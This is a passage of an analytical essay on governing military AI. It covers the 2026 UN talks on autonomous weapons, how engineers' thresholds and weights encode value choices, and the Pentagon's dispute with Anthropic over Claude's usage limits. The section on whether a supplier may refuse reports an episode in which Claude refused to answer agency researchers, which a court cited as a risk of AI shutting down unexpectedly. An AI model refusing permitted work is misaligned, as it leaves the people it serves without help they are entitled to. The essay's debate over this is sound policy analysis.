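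The ICRC wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin at once. Its main reason was that someone who activates an autonomous weapon will probably not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. It also argued that clear rules would spare manufacturers expensive redesigns. The convention's ban on blinding lasers shows that states can prohibit a weapon before it becomes widespread. But the ban may be a weak precedent for autonomous weapons, because armies had little need for blinding lasers, while autonomous drones are already useful to them in Ukraine.

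Reports conflict about whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. NPR reported that they were among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating such rules. According to Antena 3, The Guardian listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France's own statement in September falls between these positions. Its delegate said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that France would work with others on whatever could win consensus.

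The conference overran its deadline, ending shortly before five on the morning of Saturday 21 November. Its president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says that they settled on "develop". English-language reports use the word "elaborate". The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. A News, a Turkish outlet, reports that in 2028 the group must also advise states on the instrument's legal status, and a binding protocol is one of the possibilities.

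Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the last one because the experts now have to produce an instrument, not just a list of elements for one. But they must still agree by consensus, so a single government could again prevent a binding result in 2028.

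States that tire of waiting for agreement in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start the process. States have gone outside the CCW before, to negotiate the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The major military powers that stayed out of those treaties could also stay out of a new one.

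### Rules for attacks, not for aims

All of these rules apply once somebody has decided what a force is trying to achieve. The Pentagon's directive, for example, requires a weapon to stay within its commander's intentions, but it does not require her to form those intentions herself rather than take them from a planning program. The Geneva elements likewise concern how people use a weapon in an attack.

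States do indirectly require some judgment about objectives. In the final week, Britain reminded the experts that attackers must judge the military advantage they anticipate, which depends on what their side wants to accomplish, as in the fuel depot example. If a person has to make that judgment, she must at least understand the objective, but she need not have chosen it. She could weigh every attack conscientiously even if software had chosen the war's aims.

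Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to international law more broadly, and mentioned the law on when states may use force. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version narrowed the scope to humanitarian law. The broader wording would have covered the legality of going to war, but it would not have required a human to make that decision. Invading a neighbour violates the UN Charter whether a program or a general advised it.

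The Lima statement comes closest to Ryseff's concern. To use a nuclear weapon, a leader has to decide that some goal is worth the deaths and possible retaliation, and the two presidents agreed that people should keep making this decision. Neither they nor the diplomats in Geneva made a similar promise about starting a conventional war, choosing its aims or accepting a truce. They may have thought the need for people to make those decisions was too obvious to write down.

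## Which people set the objectives?

Even if every state promised to keep people in charge of a war's aims, many different people would still shape the objectives of its software. A president can state an aim in a sentence, but officers, contractors and engineers have to turn it into the numbers a program needs.

### From a president's aim to a number

Suppose a president orders her forces to stop missile attacks on an ally's capital without drawing the attacker's powerful neighbour into the war. Her order eventually reaches a program that searches drone footage for missile launchers:

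| Step | Who decides | What they decide | Do they know it is a value choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political aim | President | The capital's safety is worth a war, but not a wider one | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Theatre commander | Cut launches to five a week within a fortnight, even if that costs more aircraft | Yes |
| Targeting guidance | Staff officers and lawyers | A strike expected to kill more than five civilians needs a general's approval | Yes |
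| Specification | Contractors and military specialists | Judge the program by how accurately it sorts launchers from other vehicles | Partly |
| Labels | People who mark training images | A long truck under a tarpaulin counts as a launcher | Probably not |
| Threshold | Engineer | The program flags a vehicle when it is 60 per cent sure | Often not |
| Weights | Engineer | Launchers that fire often go to the top of the list | Often not |

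Targeting guidance also determines who can make later choices. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for strikes they expected to kill more than 30 civilians.

Lower down, people set objectives through choices that look technical. A worker who has to label each image "launcher" or "other", with no option for "unsure", might choose "launcher" whenever she is in doubt, and the program will learn to do the same. She has treated a missed launcher as worse than a wrongly marked truck, although she thinks she is only describing a picture.

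The engineer's threshold has a similar effect. Suppose the footage shows 1,000 vehicles, of which 80 are launchers. If the program flags only vehicles it rates as at least 80 per cent likely to be launchers, it misses 26 launchers and wrongly flags six civilian trucks, a total of 32 errors. At 60 per cent, it misses 10 launchers and wrongly flags 20 trucks, a total of 30 errors. An engineer told to maximise accuracy will choose 60 per cent, but a commander who thought a wrongly flagged truck even 1.2 times as bad as a missed launcher would choose 80 per cent.

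The commander doesn't need to understand the software to make this choice, because the engineer could show her both sets of results and ask which she prefers. But he has to realise that there is a choice to ask her about.

People can also leave out a value without meaning to. The president wanted to keep the neighbour out of the war, but the table doesn't show which launchers have the neighbour's military advisers beside them. The staff could mark those sites as off limits, but if the staff and the contractor each assume the other has done so, the program will rank those sites like any others.

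### The people in between

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) studies "integrators", the people who connect the developers of a military AI system with its users and fit the system into an existing organisation. The paper focuses on the decision to resort to force, where an AI might do the work of a senior analyst by setting out likely scenarios and recommending what to do.

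In their account of good practice, integrators join the first discussions between political and military leaders and explain what the technology can do. Developers, users and integrators then agree on a specification. Integrators help to select the data, combine the model with other intelligence sources, and prepare for its eventual shutdown.

The paper compares this work with introducing codes and ciphers. In 1942 American codebreakers broadcast a false message that Midway was short of water. The Japanese repeated this using their codeword "AF", which confirmed that AF, the target of their planned attack, was Midway. The failure came from how people used the code, and better training might have prevented it. But the users of a code know what they want, and they can find out that the code has failed when the enemy acts on their messages.

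A government that consults an AI about going to war may be able to say only that it wants good advice. It may also never learn whether the advice was good. If the government strikes first because a program classified troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can find out whether the invasion would have happened.

A specification has to be more precise than "good advice", so integrators may end up deciding what that means. For example, they might have to settle whether a false warning of invasion is as bad as a missed one. A program that warns ministers at a 30 per cent chance of invasion will bring them close to war more often than one that warns them at 60 per cent. The integrator who sets that threshold is influencing a decision that Ryseff wants to keep for people who understand what the country is fighting for, even if she thinks she is only adjusting an alarm.

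Müller and colleagues point out that after a failure, people usually blame either faulty design or the user, and overlook integrators. In a conceptual argument that draws on historical cases, they identify where integrators could affect a decision to fight, but they do not measure how much integrators affect it.

Ingvild Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that the capacity to choose and act is spread between people and machines and comes from how they interact. She criticises engineers' habit of listing what people and machines each do better, because such lists treat those strengths as fixed. Ryseff's division of labour is a list of this kind. An analyst who works with a ranking of launchers every day may gradually stop looking for anything the ranking leaves out, and so lose some of the strength that justified her place in the team.

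Bode also observes that programmers' design choices often involve value judgments, and that machine learning depends on people who label and relabel data. So what "the machine" decided can usually be traced back to people. Many people can influence a decision without sharing authority over it. A commander can still be responsible for the threshold, provided that somebody has recorded who chose it and has shown her what it does.

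### Up the chain, and down again

Goldfarb and Lindsay observed that senior commanders gain power when people specify their judgments in advance. The people who turn those decisions into software gain power too. For example, an army's 20 battery commanders might always have judged for themselves how close to a market they may fire, until headquarters sets a limit of 300 metres in the targeting software. The limit stops a reckless commander who would have fired at 50 metres, but it also overrides a careful one who would have held fire at 400 metres on market day. An engineer then has to decide whether the software measures from the market's edge or its centre. If the market is 200 metres across, measuring from the centre lets shells land 100 metres closer to the stalls.

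Unforeseen situations move power from headquarters to the people on duty. Suppose a launcher stops beside a broken-down school bus on an open road, and the software has no rule for this situation. If it refers the case to the person on duty, she may be a 24-year-old lieutenant working at three in the morning. Headquarters has taken over the routine decisions and left her the exceptions, which tend to be harder. If the software handles 990 cases in every 1,000, she also loses the practice those cases would have given her.

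She gets that power back only if the software recognises the case as an exception. If it has never learned to notice buses, it will apply the ordinary rule, and an engineer's choice from months earlier will determine what happens. Telling the lieutenant why the limit is 300 metres would help only in the first situation, where she could apply the reason when the number doesn't fit.

### Writing intent into weights

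In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose that commanders exercise command largely through decisions made in advance. They argue that final human approval comes too late, because by then algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets. Approval at every step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. In their model, SYNTHComm, engineers would translate a commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape everything the software does.

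The model represents a system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function strengthens or weakens each part, as an equaliser does with bass and treble. For example, a drone guarding a road would seldom leave to chase a passing vehicle if quick reactions had a low weight, but would do so more often if that weight were raised.

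The method could be much faster. If 200 drones each faced a choice every ten minutes, they would generate 1,200 approval requests an hour, while one set of weights could cover them all. The method could also help with the triage trap. A commander's concern for refugees would influence which plans the program generates, so she would not have to rely on a harmless plan reaching her shortlist.

Weights suit some values better than others. A commander may give up a little speed to save a little fuel, but she does not want any military advantage to outweigh the rule against shelling a hospital. Annett and Giordano also allow fixed constraints, so someone has to decide which of her values the software may trade away. They write that authority would move from real-time decisions to "the design and calibration of decision environments". Unless commanders learn to calibrate the software themselves,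 or at least to test the results, much of that authority will go to engineers. The essay reports no trial of the method.

It also doesn't explain how anyone would notice that the encoded intent was out of date, or who could revise it. The model adjusts to changing conditions but is designed to keep the commander's objectives fixed. If a government agrees to a ceasefire at noon, those objectives have to change. Suppose the 200 drones together make 40 attacks an hour, and it takes half an hour to write, check and transmit new weights. They will make about 20 attacks after the ceasefire, and more if jamming keeps the update from reaching some of them.

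Armies had this problem long before they used software. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after diplomats in Ghent had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. Soldiers who see the enemy celebrating may hold their fire and ask why, but a drone will hold its fire only if someone has anticipated what a ceasefire would look like from the air.

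One remedy would be to make encoded intent expire. If the weights lapsed after six hours unless the commander renewed them, a drone that lost contact with her would eventually stop attacking. But the enemy could then disarm the force by jamming its communications for six hours. She might therefore allow a long period for a ship's missile defences and a very short one for drones hunting near a town. Her staff could also record the reason for each weight, so they would know what news should make them reconsider it.

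### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies now build many of the models that military software uses, and they may want to set their own limits. In 2026 this led to a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

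On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps compel it to provide its services under a law for companies essential to national security. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others.

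Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco overturned one, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to function. The majority had no reason to think Anthropic's motives were bad, but held that they did not matter.

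The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its contracts, although Lin's injunction against the first designation remains in force, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree.

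The two sides still describe the terms differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. His claim is hard to reconcile with the court record, in which only two restrictions remained in dispute. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says the company permitted weapons development.

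The Pentagon also said it had no interest in using AI for the purposes Anthropic prohibited, which were mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to a February statement by its spokesman, Sean Parnell, reported by WFMD. If that was true, the argument was less about what the Pentagon would do with Claude that spring than about who would have the right to decide later.

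### May a supplier refuse?

The government appeals to democratic authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and Trump wrote that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Rousseau's argument that a country's war aims belong to its political community also applies here. Amodei has no more right than any other citizen to choose those aims.

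There is also a practical argument. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. An officer in the middle of an attack could not wait for such a call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses.

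Anthropic replied that it was not trying to make military decisions. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause, and that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was written before anyone anticipated what AI makes possible. It also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer similarly told the court that the government could simply not buy the model.

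A manufacturer can refuse to make cluster bombs without overruling the air force that wants them. Refusal comes closer to overruling when a force depends on a product and the supplier can withdraw it during a war. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

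The evidence for that danger is mixed. Lin found it undisputed that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what officers ask it. The usage policy is a contractual promise that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The appeals court answered that the company trains every new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin describes what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but says that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

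Anthropic therefore probably could not have stopped an operation already under way, but it could influence what the next model would refuse to do. Testing could remove much of that risk. The Pentagon already tests each new version before approving it for use, and a contract could let it keep the old version until it was satisfied with the new one.

Anthropic's reasons also differ in authority. A manufacturer often knows more than the buyer about whether its product is safe for some purpose, so a general who ignored its warning would be taking an unnecessary risk. But that warning should no longer count if trials show the product has become reliable. A company has no special expertise in whether a use is morally wrong. It may refuse to take part, as a citizen may refuse a job, but it cannot decide that for the country.

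Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, but she ruled that its punishment of Anthropic was unlawful. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A supplier facing that risk has less reason to tell the Pentagon that its model is not ready.

### The terms other companies accepted

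At the February meeting, Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Those suppliers' published and reported terms vary more than he suggested.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The clause it published in *Our Agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows all lawful purposes but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept its own safety software running and limited the deal to cloud computing, saying this would keep its models out of the weapons themselves. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo.

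Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted "all lawful use" of its AI in classified systems. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. The terms reportedly included a statement that its AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Some employees disagreed with the Pentagon's position. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to Clearinghouse.

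OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons sound alike, but different people can change them. OpenAI's depends partly on Pentagon policy, mainly Directive 3000.09, which is due to be updated. If the new version requires less human control, OpenAI's limit will loosen too, unless another law or regulation still requires that control. Anthropic's would have stayed in place until the company agreed to change it. If Congress wrote a limit into law, neither an AI company nor the Pentagon could remove it alone.
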